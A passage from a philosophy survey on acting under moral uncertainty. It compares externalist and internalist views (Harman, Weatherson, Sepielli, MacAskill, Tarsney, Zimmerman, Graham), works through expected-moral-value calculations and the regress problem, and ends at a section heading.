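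Harman's main argument also concerns blame. Harman holds that a person is blameworthy for an act only if she subjectively should not have done it. Suppose someone kills an innocent man, certain that loyalty to his gang requires it. If what he subjectively should do depended on his moral beliefs, he would be doing what he subjectively should and would not be blameworthy, but Harman thinks he clearly is.

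Sepielli (2017) replies that internalists should use how probable the evidence makes a moral claim, not how confident the agent is in it. The gang member may be certain that he has a duty to kill, but his evidence presumably makes this very improbable. Harman had considered a similar revision and thought it would not help. If testimony can justify moral beliefs, then the people who raised the gang member might have justified his, and Harman would still blame him. The success of Harman's argument depends on whether ignorance of morality is ever an excuse.

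An internalist might instead argue that the two views are compatible. Bob should teach Sue to drive relative to the actual facts, and also relative to his beliefs about ordinary facts. The internalist means only that he should not relative to everything he believes, including his moral doubts. Harman rejects this reply because Actualism is also a view about what Bob should do in light of everything he believes, and it implies that his moral doubts make no difference.

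Harman grants that "Bob should not teach Sue" has a true reading, namely that this is what he should do if he lets his moral beliefs decide, but denies that this truth is interesting. Nora knows that scientists agree that the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it is not. If she lets Tom's word decide, she should believe Tom, but we can't infer from this what she should believe. Sepielli answers that the internalist's claim is interesting because it identifies Bob's best attempt at doing what he has objective reason to do. The comparison with Nora does seem a little unfair, because she has to ignore the scientists to believe Tom, whereas the internalist doesn't ask Bob to ignore anything.

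Harman has a better comparison, also about belief. In it, Mary mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one and correctly sees that it leads to a particular conclusion. She still should not believe that conclusion. So a person's opinion about how she should think does not settle how she should think, and perhaps the same is true of how she should act.

Weatherson takes the parallel much further in the second half of his book. He holds that only new evidence bearing on a claim can oblige a rational person to change her confidence in it, so evidence about the quality of her own reasoning does not count. Russell discusses Weatherson's example of Milica, whose reliable friend Danail says he saw a mutual acquaintance at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing testimony. Weatherson thinks she should stay as confident as before, because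 the drug is no evidence that Danail is wrong or unreliable. He even thinks a person can rationally believe that a team won last night while believing that it is irrational for her to do so. Russell finds the verdict about Milica hard to accept, since good evidence is of little use to someone who has reason to think she will misread it. Harman is more cautious about such cases. He describes George, who reasons well but has a 10 per cent doubt about his method because of someone he respects. Harman finds it plausible that George should be slightly less confident of his conclusion, and says Actualists need not deny this, because belief and action may differ in this respect. An externalist about moral principles can therefore reject what Weatherson says about Milica.

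### What Zania can do with the answer

Zania faces pranksters like Antoine's. They will play a prank on Vicky and 100 other people unless Zania herself plays one on Vicky. Doing so would have the best consequences, but it might use Vicky as a mere means, and Zania does not know which consideration should take priority. Weatherson says that she should play the prank if consequentialism is true and should not if the opposing theory is true, and that there is nothing more to say.

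Russell complains that this gives her no guidance. In Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*, an old man tells Mookie always to do the right thing, which doesn't help him decide whether to turn an angry crowd away from Sal and his son and against Sal's pizzeria. Weatherson argues that externalism does offer some guidance, and that internalists face a regress, since people who are unsure about morality can be just as unsure which rule to follow when they are unsure. Russell himself wonders whether "do the best you can" is any more useful than the old man's advice.

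Externalists can give Zania more specific advice than "do the right thing". If consequentialism is true, their advice is to play the prank, but she cannot tell that this is good advice.

Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, defends the connection between norms and guidance against Weatherson and others. Internalists often say that a norm must be able to guide people, and that only norms about people's own states of mind can always do so. Their critics answer that people do not always know their own minds. Someone who is only just cold may be unable to tell that she is, so she cannot use the norm "If you are cold, dance." Bradley agrees, but points out that she can tell that she is not hot and can use a norm about not being hot instead. There is always some norm that she can use, even if it is not always the same one. Bradley combines all these norms into an "Uber-norm",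 which specifies what to do or believe given each body of evidence that a person could have access to.

This does not help Zania much. She knows her own state of mind well enough, but not what she ought to do in that state. Bradley does not require people to have the Uber-norm explicitly in mind, and suggests that they can follow it as speakers follow rules of grammar they could not state. But then the norm applies even to people who would sincerely reject it. To that extent it is external in Weatherson's sense, although it is only about the agent's own mind.

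### Allowing for the chance that externalism is true

In *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?*, Johnson King (2022) considers someone who rejects externalism but is not certain that it is false, and who thinks that people who are unsure about morality should maximise expected moral value. We can suppose that this person divides her confidence among three moral theories and that we can measure their verdicts on one scale, though this second assumption is controversial.

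| | Theory 1 (60%) | Theory 2 (20%) | Theory 3 (20%) | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Act 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Act 3 | 2 | 6 | 50 | 12.4 |

Her rule selects act 3. But she also thinks externalism might be true, and wants to take this into account by the same method. To do so, she needs to know how much value each act has according to externalism. Externalism gives each act whatever value the true theory gives it, and she does not know which theory is true. She therefore cannot fill in the column for externalism or complete the calculation.

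She should not leave externalism out the way some philosophers leave out the possibility that nothing matters, because externalism does rank her options, even though she cannot know the ranking. She could give each act a range of values, such as 2 to 10 for act 1, but if the ranges overlap, she may still not know which act to choose.

Johnson King solves this by dividing the possibility that externalism is true into three, one for each theory. If her confidence in externalism is *q*, her confidence that externalism and theory 1 are both true is 0.6*q*, and for each of the other theories it is 0.2*q*. Externalism then contributes *q* × (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4) = 7.2*q* to the value of act 1. If the rest of her confidence is in her own rule, that rule contributes 7.2 × (1 − *q*), so the total is 7.2 whatever *q* is. The values of the other acts don't depend on *q* either, so changing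 her confidence in externalism doesn't change what she should do.

This result is neat, but it assumes that the truth of externalism is independent of which moral theory is true, and Johnson King is not sure that it is. The method also leaves out any theory that the person using it is certain is false, although according to externalism that theory could be the one she ought to follow. The result is not an argument against externalism, because if theory 1 is true, an externalist will say that she ought to do act 1, even though her calculation still favors act 3.

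Johnson King also thinks the "should" in rules for morally uncertain people is a moral one. Someone can accept that such a rule requires her to do something and still ask whether to do it. If that is right, externalism could be true about what Zania morally should do without answering the deliberative question she is asking.

### Moral facts and other facts

Weatherson ends the 2014 paper with a doubt about whether there are moral facts. The difference he sees between moral and factual uncertainty suggests that moral claims do not state facts in the way claims about pills do. But he also thinks the moral facts matter more than anyone's reasonable beliefs about them, which suggests that there are such facts.

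Weatherson sees no contradiction here, provided that we do not take the word "fact" too seriously. Expressivists, for example, think that moral judgments express attitudes or plans, yet some of them still talk of moral facts. Weatherson would also like his view to be compatible with a more robust moral realism. He would then need to show that the kind of truth something is has little bearing on how it should affect our decisions, and he says he does not know how to do this.

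A realist might appeal to Hedden's suggestion that we can in principle work out the moral facts by thinking. But the same is true of arithmetic. If the safe dose of a drug depends on a calculation that a doctor has no time to finish, surely she should allow for her uncertainty about the answer, even though she could in principle work it out. Weatherson also thinks that moral principles bind people who could not reasonably be expected to accept them, so he cannot explain their authority by saying they are easy to discover.

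Expressivism may not suit Weatherson perfectly either. Johnson King draws on Allan Gibbard, an expressivist who says that judgments about what to do are like plans. "Buy low, sell high" is not a plan for an investor who cannot tell when prices are low. Similarly, Zania cannot plan to play the prank if consequentialism is true and refrain otherwise. Expressivism can more easily accommodate Weatherson's verdict on Hannibal, because any of us can plan to save equally for a son and a daughter if we are ever in Hannibal's position, whatever we might then believe about daughters.

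## The view that uncertainty about morality changes what you ought to do

We can plan to save equally for a son and a daughter because we are already sure that a good parent would. Internalists about moral principles are more interested in people who are not sure. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20. She could eat out or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant ordinary facts, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she may eat out.

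Alice has to do something with the money. Telling her to buy the nets if morality requires it does not help, because she is unsure whether it does. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, says that the main reason for being an internalist has always been that people in her position need guidance, and only a rule that takes account of their uncertainty can provide it. She cannot escape the problem by ignoring it, because someone who knows she is uncertain and acts anyway takes what Sepielli calls a "leap of faith", and in doing so implicitly accepts some view about how to act when uncertain.

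Some ways of acting under moral uncertainty also seem more sensible than others. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she is not certain. The risotto is the better choice if animals matter and no worse if they don't. MacAskill and colleagues therefore think that ordering the foie gras would be inappropriate in some sense, even if animals don't matter.

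Susan, a doctor, faces a harder choice. She has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is sure she should maximise total welfare, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's. The book gives the welfare each patient would have, so we can work out the value of each option.

| | If only human welfare counts | If both count equally | Expected value |
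|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either view, yet it seems to be the only responsible choice. The case resembles Jill's choice between three drugs, except that Susan is uncertain only about morality.

Suppose Susan could also pay five dollars for a letter from her future self, who will have thought much longer about chimpanzees. It seems sensible to buy the letter and follow its advice. But if only human welfare counts, the best thing to do is to give Anne the whole drug now, and if human and chimpanzee welfare count equally, it is to give Charlotte the whole drug now. In either case, it is best to keep the five dollars. An externalist who thinks Susan ought to do what the true theory requires must therefore say that she ought not to buy the letter. Weatherson agrees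 that moral reflection is good practice, and explains it as an attempt to organise and reconcile our values. This may explain why Susan thinks about chimpanzees, but not why she should buy the letter when every theory she takes seriously implies that she should save her money.

### Choosing what is most likely to be permissible

Catholic theologians argued for centuries about how to act when moral authorities disagree. Sepielli describes two extreme answers. Rigorists held that a person sins by doing anything that might be objectively sinful, whereas laxists held that she does not sin as long as the act might be objectively innocent.

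Weatherson shows that a rule much like the rigorists' undermines itself. Under this rule, it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other option is definitely permissible. Suppose a woman is sure of the rule, sure that eating vegetables is permissible, and almost sure that eating meat is permissible. She can then deduce that it is wrong for her to eat meat, so she should not be almost sure that it is permissible. Anyone who accepts the rule therefore has to be certain whether eating meat is permissible, which is absurd because the question is hard.

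Internalists can avoid this result by saying that the rule concerns a different "ought". MacAskill and colleagues distinguish the first-level "ought" of moral theories such as utilitarianism from the second-level "ought" of a rule for moral uncertainty, which depends on our confidence in those theories. Susan can then conclude that she ought, at the second level, to split the drug, while still believing that splitting it is wrong at the first.

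One simple second-level rule is to follow whichever theory you think most likely. Its results depend on how we count theories. In an example from the same book, Tracy has 2 per cent confidence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The act that utilitarianism requires is wrong according to all 98 versions, but utilitarianism is still the theory she thinks most likely, so under the rule she should do something she is 98 per cent sure is wrong.

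It seems better to choose the option that is most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. Weatherson attributes this rule to Ted Lockhart, so we will call it Lockhart's rule, though MacAskill and colleagues point out that he suggested it but ultimately rejected it. It gives the right answer in Tracy's case, but it doesn't account for how wrong an act might be. Suppose you are 51 per cent confident in a theory on which one act is permissible and another is slightly wrong, and 49 per cent confident in a theory on which the first is gravely wrong and the second is permissible. Under Lockhart's rule you should do the first, which seems reckless. The rule also ranks splitting the drug last among Susan's options, because she is certain that splitting it is not permissible. Sepielli concludes that to work out what an uncertain person ought to do, we need to know how strong the reasons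 for and against each option might be, as well as how likely each option is to be "wrong" or "permissible".

### Choosing what has the highest expected moral value

Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, takes account of strength by calculating expected value over rival moral claims instead of possible outcomes. If P(*T*) is the agent's confidence in a theory *T*, and V*ₜ*(*a*) is the value of act *a* according to that theory, the expected moral value of the act is

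EMV(*a*) = Σ P(*T*) × V*ₜ*(*a*).

We can call the instruction to maximise this quantity Sepielli's rule. MacAskill and colleagues defend nearly the same rule, but speak of an option's "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing it. They argue that expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about ordinary facts, and that treating moral uncertainty differently would be arbitrary.

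Weatherson constructed a case in which the two rules conflict. A woman has four options. Option A is in fact right, but she thinks it would be horrible, and she divides all her confidence among three theories that are presumably all false. The theories give the other options the following values, where zero means an option is permissible and a negative number means it is wrong.

| | Theory X (0.5) | Theory Y (0.1) | Theory Z (0.4) | Probability that it is permissible | Expected moral value |
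|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

For example, X and Y both permit B, so the probability that B is permissible is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The expected value of D is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −1. Weatherson prints −2, but the error does not affect the ranking. Lockhart's rule selects B and ranks D below C, while Sepielli's selects D and ranks B below C.

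D looks like the better choice because it is probably wrong but not very wrong, whereas B has a 40 per cent chance of being terrible. But this judgment relies on comparing a loss of 20 according to Z with a loss of 1 according to X.

### Comparing values across theories

A moral theory may imply that the difference in value between two acts is twice as great as the difference between two others, but this does not fix a unit. We could multiply all of the theory's values by ten without changing the theory, just as we can measure a room in inches instead of feet without changing its size. We can convert feet into inches because we can measure the same wall in both. It is much less clear how to convert the utilitarian's units of happiness into units of respect for rights.

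Unlike Lockhart's rule, Sepielli's requires converting values from X, Y and Z to a common scale. Suppose X and Y already share a scale, and we multiply Z's values by some number *k*. The expected value of B is then −8*k*, while that of D is still −1, because D's value under Z is zero. If *k* is less than one eighth, B has a higher expected value than D, and Sepielli's rule gives the same result as Lockhart's.

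Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, mentions several ways of choosing a scale. Lockhart proposed stretching or shrinking each theory's values until the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every theory. Setting this gap to 1 for B, C and D gives yet another answer.

| Scale | B | C | D | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherson's numbers | −8 | −7 | −1 | D |
| Z's values divided by ten | −0.8 | −3.4 | −1 | B |
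| Equal gaps between best and worst | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.52 | C |

MacAskill has proposed giving each theory's values the same variance, which measures how widely they spread around their average. This method also selects C from these three options. So people who accept Sepielli's rule and have the same confidence in the same theories can disagree about what to do because they use different scales.

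*Moral Uncertainty* responds by matching the decision rule to the information that an agent's moral theories provide. If the theories assign comparable values to her options, MacAskill and colleagues say that she should maximise expected choiceworthiness. If the theories have no common unit, they put them on the same scale by equalising the variance of their values. If a theory only ranks options from best to worst, they treat the decision like an election, with each theory's ranking as a ballot. This is more careful than applying one formula to every case, but it adds another source of uncertainty, since the agent must also decide whether her theories are comparable.

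They think that comparisons between theories are often meaningful. MacAskill has defended a universal scale, on which all moral theories assign options values from the same set. Tarsney finds this plausible, though MacAskill's argument for it does not fully convince him. On this view, a woman who does not know how to scale Z is actually unsure which of several theories is true, which differ in how serious the same wrongs are. She can divide her confidence among them and apply Sepielli's rule as before.

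This makes the calculation possible, but it gives a great deal of influence to the theories with the largest numbers. Suppose the woman gives nine tenths of her confidence in Z to the version with values divided by ten, and one tenth to the original. The expected value of B is then 0.36 × (−2) + 0.04 × (−20) = −1.52, so D again has the higher expected value, and the original version has changed the result even though it has only 4 per cent of her total confidence.

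### The regress

Suppose Weatherson's agent reads both Lockhart and Sepielli and cannot decide which of them is right, a question moral philosophers have not settled either. As a compromise, she decides never to do what any plausible rule for moral uncertainty ranks last. Both rules rank A last, so she eliminates it first. Of the remaining options, Lockhart's rule ranks D last and Sepielli's ranks B last, so she chooses C.

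But she could doubt the compromise too. She might instead follow whichever rule she finds more convincing, or avoid the option that either rule ranks last by the widest margin. She would need another rule to choose among these proposals. An internalist can keep supplying rules, in which case she may never reach a decision, or can insist that one of them applies to her whether or not she accepts it. Weatherson concludes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist", and that it is better to impose a standard about what is really valuable than a technical one about managing uncertainty.

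Sepielli named this difficulty the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should you look before you leap*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. It is embarrassing for internalists because they complained that externalism gives Alice no guidance. If guidance has to take account of everything a person is unsure about, internalism may not give her any either.

Tarsney turns the problem into a formal argument. Its target is thoroughgoing internalism, the view that no rule applies to a person regardless of what she believes about it. In simplified form, the premises are:

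1. A person may rationally choose an option only if a true rule permits it and her beliefs bring her under that rule.
2. If thoroughgoing internalism is true, a rule permitting an option cannot settle the matter for a person who gives any credence to a rival rule at the same level that forbids it, unless a higher rule that applies to her permits the option.
3. A reasonable person has at least a little doubt about every option at every level.
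4. A perfectly reasonable person can sometimes act rationally.

The first three premises imply that, if thoroughgoing internalism is true, a reasonable person may never do anything. This contradicts the fourth, so Tarsney rejects thoroughgoing internalism.

The second premise is very demanding. People often act on beliefs they slightly doubt, so an internalist might hold that a rule applies to anyone who is, say, 95 per cent confident in it. This would help some people, but not an agent who is evenly divided between Lockhart and Sepielli. She could also doubt that 95 per cent is the right threshold.

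### Whether the regress comes to an end

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the regress is unlikely to be a problem for any human being. A person may be able to be uncertain at each level, but it does not follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once. It is hard even to understand what uncertainty at the fourth level would be. They sketch a procedure in which a person moves up a level whenever she is uncertain, and stops at the first level where she is not. She does not need to be certain of the theory she finds there, since it is enough that she has never considered doubting it.

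This gives almost everybody an answer, but strangely, whether they get one depends on how far they reflect. If Weatherson's agent never thinks to question her compromise, she ought to choose C. If she sees that the compromise is arbitrary, she has to keep moving to higher levels. Careful thought would then make it harder to find out what she ought to do, and a person who could think without limit might never find out. MacAskill and colleagues also admit that their procedure applies even to people who reject it. They call this "strict liability", a phrase borrowed from John Broome, and argue that no theory can avoid it. Even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who do not think they should do as they see fit. The same is true of the Uber-norm that Bradley proposed in 2026, which would need an instruction for somebody who has just read Lockhart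 and Sepielli.

Another hope is that the rules will eventually agree. In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Trammell (2021) proves that under certain conditions a person's uncertainty at higher and higher levels converges on a precise value for each option. As Tarsney explains, one condition is that every rule must compromise. If the rules at one level value an option at 2 and at 10, each rule at the next level must give it a value strictly between them. The rules must also assign numerical values, not just rankings. Lockhart's rule does not obviously assign such values, and the rule of following your favourite theory does not compromise, so the proof may not apply to anyone who takes either rule seriously. Nor does the result help the woman in Weatherson's example.

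Sepielli has also suggested that a person can be uncertain without being conscious of it. In a passage Tarsney quotes, he compares this to playing music. He would not bet his life on what a guitar's strings are, but he can play a chord without hesitating, whereas on a banjo he has to try. Similarly, a person may act on a high-level rule without feeling lost, though she would admit on reflection that it might be false. Sepielli concedes that this explains how we manage to act, but not why we are entitled to. He still thinks it is better to take a leap of faith about a high-level rule than about an ordinary moral one. That would give Alice a reason to think about rules for moral uncertainty, but she would still have to take a leap of faith.

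### Separate levels

An internalist could refuse to look for a final answer. In *What to do when you don't know what to do when...* (2014), Sepielli imagines Solomon, who thinks retribution is probably a good reason to jail Norman, a murderer. Someone who has written a book on moral uncertainty advises Solomon to free Norman because Solomon is not certain about retribution. Solomon jails him anyway. Sepielli considers both the answer that freeing Norman was more rational and the answer that jailing him was.

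We could accept both answers by assigning them to different levels. Freeing Norman may be what Solomon ought to do given his doubts about retribution, while jailing him may be what he ought to do given his views about how to handle such doubts. This is consistent and avoids a regress, because each level has its own "ought" that doesn't depend on the next. It also explains how Susan can knowingly do something slightly wrong. But Solomon cannot both jail Norman and free him, so he needs a single answer, as Jill did when her friend offered her three, and distinguishing the levels doesn't settle which one he should act on.

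In *Do the Right Thing*, Mason (2017) argues that acting rightly in the subjective sense requires being "in the right ballpark" to begin with. Someone who accepts a moral theory and is unsure how to apply it can meet this condition, but someone who is seriously uncertain about morality itself cannot, although she can act according to her conscience. Mason accepts that this leaves some people without an answer. The view avoids the regress, but it gives up much of what internalists wanted, since Alice may well be one of those people.

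### Stopping at a requirement of rationality

Tarsney accepts that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they think of it, but denies that it has to be a moral principle. He chooses a version of enkrasia, the requirement to intend what you believe you ought to do. The usual version requires nothing of people who are unsure what they ought to do, so he adopts a generalisation by Ralph Wedgwood that requires them to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Weatherson's agent would then be rationally required to choose D on the original numbers, even if she had excellent reasons for preferring Lockhart's rule.

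This seems to conflict with the idea behind internalism, because it requires her to act against her own considered view of how to decide. Tarsney replies that rationality requires our choices to fit our beliefs about the reasons for and against them, so her belief that B might be terrible counts against choosing B. Beliefs about rationality itself are not of this kind, and thinking it would be irrational to choose D does not in itself count against D. To be rational, a person must also meet the standard of rationality, whatever it turns out to be, even if she doubts it.

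This is the best of the replies. It shows that the regress leaves room for internalism about moral principles, because a rule can take account of a person's moral doubts without taking account of her doubts about the rule. It is less clear that the nature of rationality requires us to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Tarsney uses that version mainly as a simple example and leans towards a weaker principle, stochastic dominance, which rules out an option only if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. By itself, this principle rules out none of B, C and D. For instance, B is more likely than D to have a value of at least 0 (0.6 against 0.4), but D is more likely than B to have a value of at least −1 (0.9 against 0.6). Tarsney thinks the two principles would nearly always agree in more realistic circumstances.

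The problem of scale arises here too, because a woman who is certain that she should maximise expected choiceworthiness may still not know how to compare X with Z. She could look for a rule for comparing them, then for a rule for choosing among such rules. Tarsney doubts that the concept of rationality includes any method of comparison, so he relies on the universal scale to turn her question into ordinary uncertainty about which theory is true. He says he is not entirely sure that this works.

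Weatherson can still ask why we should stop at rationality rather than at morality. Tarsney answers with the example of a woman who is justifiably certain that she has most reason to favour her friends and family. If utilitarianism is true and applies to everyone regardless of belief, she is rationally forbidden to do what she is certain she has most reason to do, which is hard to accept. But Tarsney's own principle implies that if Hannibal is certain he has most reason to save only for his son, doing anything else would be irrational. Tarsney can say that Hannibal's choice is rational but wrong. He even grants that acting rationally matters only insofar as it generally helps us do what we really have most reason to do, and it does not help in Hannibal's case.

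## Choosing a safe option that you know is not the best

An objectivist can describe Jill's choice much as Tarsney can describe Hannibal's, as rational but wrong. But Hannibal thinks he is doing right. If Jill is an objectivist and gives the safe drug, she knows that it is not the one she ought to give, because one of the others would cure her patient completely. In its simplest form, the argument against objectivism is:

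1. Jill ought to give drug A, the safe one.
2. If objectivism is true, she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, and so ought not to give A.
3. Therefore, objectivism is false.

Jackson aimed this argument only at consequentialists. Spelman points out that it also threatens any objectivist who thinks the rightness of some acts depends on their consequences, and few moral theories make consequences irrelevant when a doctor is choosing a drug.

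Objectivists usually answer by distinguishing wrongness from blame. They agree that Jill would deserve blame for giving B or C, but deny that she therefore ought to give A. This answer worked fairly well for the doctor with two pills, because she was trying to do what she objectively ought to do. Jill is not trying to do that, since giving A rules it out. Moore thought that we could act on justified beliefs about what is best and accept that some of them would be false. But Jill's belief that A is not the best drug is justified and true. Objectivists therefore have to explain why she would deserve blame for trying to give the right drug but not for deliberately giving a wrong one.

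### Knowing that an act is wrong

Zimmerman strengthens the argument with a premise about conscientious people. A review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why he needs three options. Suppose a patient has an annoying but harmless condition. Penicillin would cure it, but for all the doctor knows, it might be poison. Objectivism implies that she ought to prescribe it, which sounds wrong. But a doctor who accepts objectivism can withhold the penicillin with a clear conscience, because she does not know whether withholding it is wrong. Jill does not have this excuse, because she knows that the safe option is not the best.

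Zimmerman's additional premise is that a morally conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong. We can then argue as follows:

1. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give A, even if she knew that objectivism was true.
2. A conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong.
3. A doctor who knew that objectivism was true would believe that giving A was wrong.
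4. Therefore, no conscientious doctor in Jill's position could know that objectivism was true.

If objectivism were true, it is hard to see why a conscientious doctor couldn't know it. Zimmerman concludes that it is false. This version of the argument relies less on our intuitions about the word "ought" and more on what good people would do, and objectivists agree with everyone else about that. In a critical notice of Zimmerman's earlier book, Clayton Littlejohn jokes that even the ghost of G. E. Moore is supposed to recommend the safe drug.

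Kiesewetter argues, more seriously, that objectivism would misguide Jill. She knows that she ought to give the cure and that she can't do so if she gives A, so she can infer that she ought not to give A. Enkrasia then requires her to intend not to give it. Since objectivism also implies that she ought not to leave John untreated, she has to pick B or C, accepting an even chance of killing him for an even chance of clearing up his skin. A doctor who believes objectivism must therefore be either irrational or dangerous. Kiesewetter thinks that Thomson's later view has the same result if Jill knows that someone could identify the cure but has no idea who.

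The weak point in this argument is the inference from "I ought to give the cure" to "I ought not to give A". Chappell rejected a similar inference when discussing the new miners puzzle. If Jill set A aside and guessed, she might choose the drug that kills, so she does not know that setting A aside would make things better. An objectivist who agrees with Chappell can say that Jill has no available plan that she believes she ought to follow, so enkrasia does not require her to intend anything.

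This may answer the charge of misguidance, but it does not answer Zimmerman. Objectivists normally count an act as wrong if the agent has a better alternative, and Jill knows that A has one. So she still gives A while believing that it is wrong.

### A small wrong to avoid a great one

Graham accepts this description of Jill but rejects the premise that conscientious people never knowingly do wrong. He argues in *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* that the more wrong an option is, the more a conscientious person cares about avoiding it. She can usually find something permissible to do, so she avoids everything she believes is wrong. When she can't tell which option is permissible, she may choose one she knows is slightly wrong for fear of doing something much worse. Krister Bykvist, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, also thinks that people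 can sometimes knowingly do wrong without discredit.

The appeal to degrees is essential because Jill cannot be trying to minimise her chance of acting wrongly. That chance is certain if she gives A and only even if she gives B or C. Let us keep the earlier values of 10 for a complete cure, 8 for relief and −1000 for death, and suppose that the seriousness of a wrong is the amount by which the act falls short of the best one available.

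| Drug | Wrong done if B is the cure | Wrong done if C is the cure | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1,010 | 505 |
| C | 1,010 | 0 | 505 |

Jill can choose A and be certain of doing a wrong of 2, or take an even chance of doing a wrong of 1,010. So a conscientious doctor would choose A.

But expected value gives the same ranking. The expected shortfall of an act is the expected value of the best option, whichever that turns out to be, minus the expected value of the act. In Jill's case the best option is always worth 10, so the expected wrong of giving A is 10 − 8 = 2 and that of giving B is 10 − (−495) = 505. The expected value of the best option is the same whichever drug she gives, so minimising expected wrong always selects the same act as maximising expected value.

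### What is left to disagree about

Zimmerman replied that Graham's objectivism differs from his own view only in terminology. Smith builds on this reply, arguing that if Graham's theory recommends different acts from Zimmerman's, its recommendations are implausible, and if it recommends the same acts, it does not seriously challenge Zimmerman's theory.

The two theories could support different acts if the seriousness of a wrong were not equal to its shortfall. Suppose Jill is 90 per cent sure that B is the cure, and that the wrong drug would only give John a painful rash, worth −5. The expected value of B is now 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, more than the 8 for A. But suppose Graham thinks that making a patient worse is three times as serious as its shortfall of 15. Then the expected wrong of giving B is 0.1 × 45 = 4.5, compared with 2 for A, so a conscientious doctor will give A.

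This recommendation does not seem implausible, since we expect doctors to take special care not to do harm. But a prospectivist who agrees with Graham can give the rash a value of −35, which lowers the expected value of B to 5.5. Zimmerman means his values to reflect whatever matters morally, so it is hard to think of a sensible ranking of wrongs that he could not copy. An objectivist might also be able to copy Zimmerman. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman’s Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2018) argues that Zimmerman never clearly and coherently distinguishes his view from the objective one.

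The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* suggests that there may be no real dispute. Perhaps objectivists emphasise what a conscientious person ultimately cares about, while their opponents emphasise how she should decide. The post also calls it odd to use "wrongness" for something that comes in degrees. The word "wrong" suggests a line that one either crosses or does not, which encourages the mistake of looking for the option most likely to be right.

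We rank some wrongs as worse than others, as with murder and shoplifting, but we would not ordinarily count Jill's choice as a wrong at all. According to the review of Zimmerman's book, it would be strange for her to hand over the safe drug while thinking, "I know this is wrong, but…" Little seems to follow from her thinking it, either. In Graham's view she deserves no blame, and she has no reason to choose differently next time.

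### Where the recommendation comes from

Objectivism alone does not explain why Jill should avoid the greater risk. Smith (2022) points out in *Moral Decision Guides* that it concerns only what is right given the actual facts and does not address risk. Graham filled the gap in his 2010 defence of objectivism with what he called a pragmatic "ought", which concerns means and ends. In the subjective sense of this "ought", a person ought to do whatever the correct decision theory recommends given her preferences and the probabilities she assigns. Jill wants to avoid serious wrongs, so she pragmatically ought to give A. The devil uses the same "ought" when he tells himself he ought to cause a plague because an earthquake would produce less suffering.

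Graham can therefore reject the simplest version of the argument by agreeing that "Jill ought to give A" is true but denying that it states a moral obligation. But suppose that Jill's conscience lapses and she gives John one of the dangerous drugs. Before she learns the result, she comes to her senses and thinks, "I ought to have given him A." This sounds like a moral thought. Graham answers that a pragmatic "ought" takes on the character of the goals behind it, and that Jill's goals are moral.

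Smith objects that we would still say Jill ought to give A if she had no moral goals and did not care whether John lived. Graham later revised the account so that the relevant goals are those we think Jill ideally should have, the goals of a conscientious person. Smith replies that there are many kinds of ideals, including financial and athletic ones, and that we must have a moral ideal in mind when we talk about Jill, so our claim is a moral one after all.

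The objection to the original account is convincing, but Graham can resist the objection to the revised one. A claim about what it would be rational for a conscientious person to do can mention morality without stating a moral requirement, just as "A burglar ought to wear gloves" mentions burglars without stating a principle of burglary.

Spelman tries to avoid the pragmatic sense of "ought" by applying to Jill the argument he used about Amanda and the fire alarm. If Jill gave A and later learned that B was the cure, she would not say that she had violated a moral obligation, and nobody uses that phrase in a merely pragmatic sense. Graham could answer that the phrase is too serious for such a small wrong. Somebody who arrives two minutes late for lunch has broken a promise, but would sound pompous if they confessed to violating a moral obligation. This answer would not work for Amanda, because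 people died, but hers is not a three-option case.

Smith's other, more fundamental complaint is that Graham gives Jill two conflicting "oughts", a moral one that rules out A and a pragmatic one that requires it. Yet Graham rejects the idea that "ought" has separate objective and subjective moral senses because a person who is deciding needs one answer. Jill can reasonably ask which "ought" to follow, and Graham thinks she should follow the pragmatic one.

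Kiesewetter notes that Graham and Bykvist both defend objectivism only about moral obligation, and leave open how moral obligation relates to the "ought" that settles a decision. This limit makes their reply to Zimmerman consistent, but it is a large concession, because the objectivist no longer claims to answer Jill's question, "What ought I to do?"

Many philosophers think that what someone ought to do, in the deliberative sense, can differ from what they are morally obliged to do, for instance when doing their duty would mean a ruinous sacrifice. But in those cases something other than morality competes with it. Jill has no competing interest, because her only concern is to treat John as well as she can. If the reasons for giving A are all moral and together decisive, it is hard to see what makes giving it morally wrong.

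### Recklessness as a fact among the others

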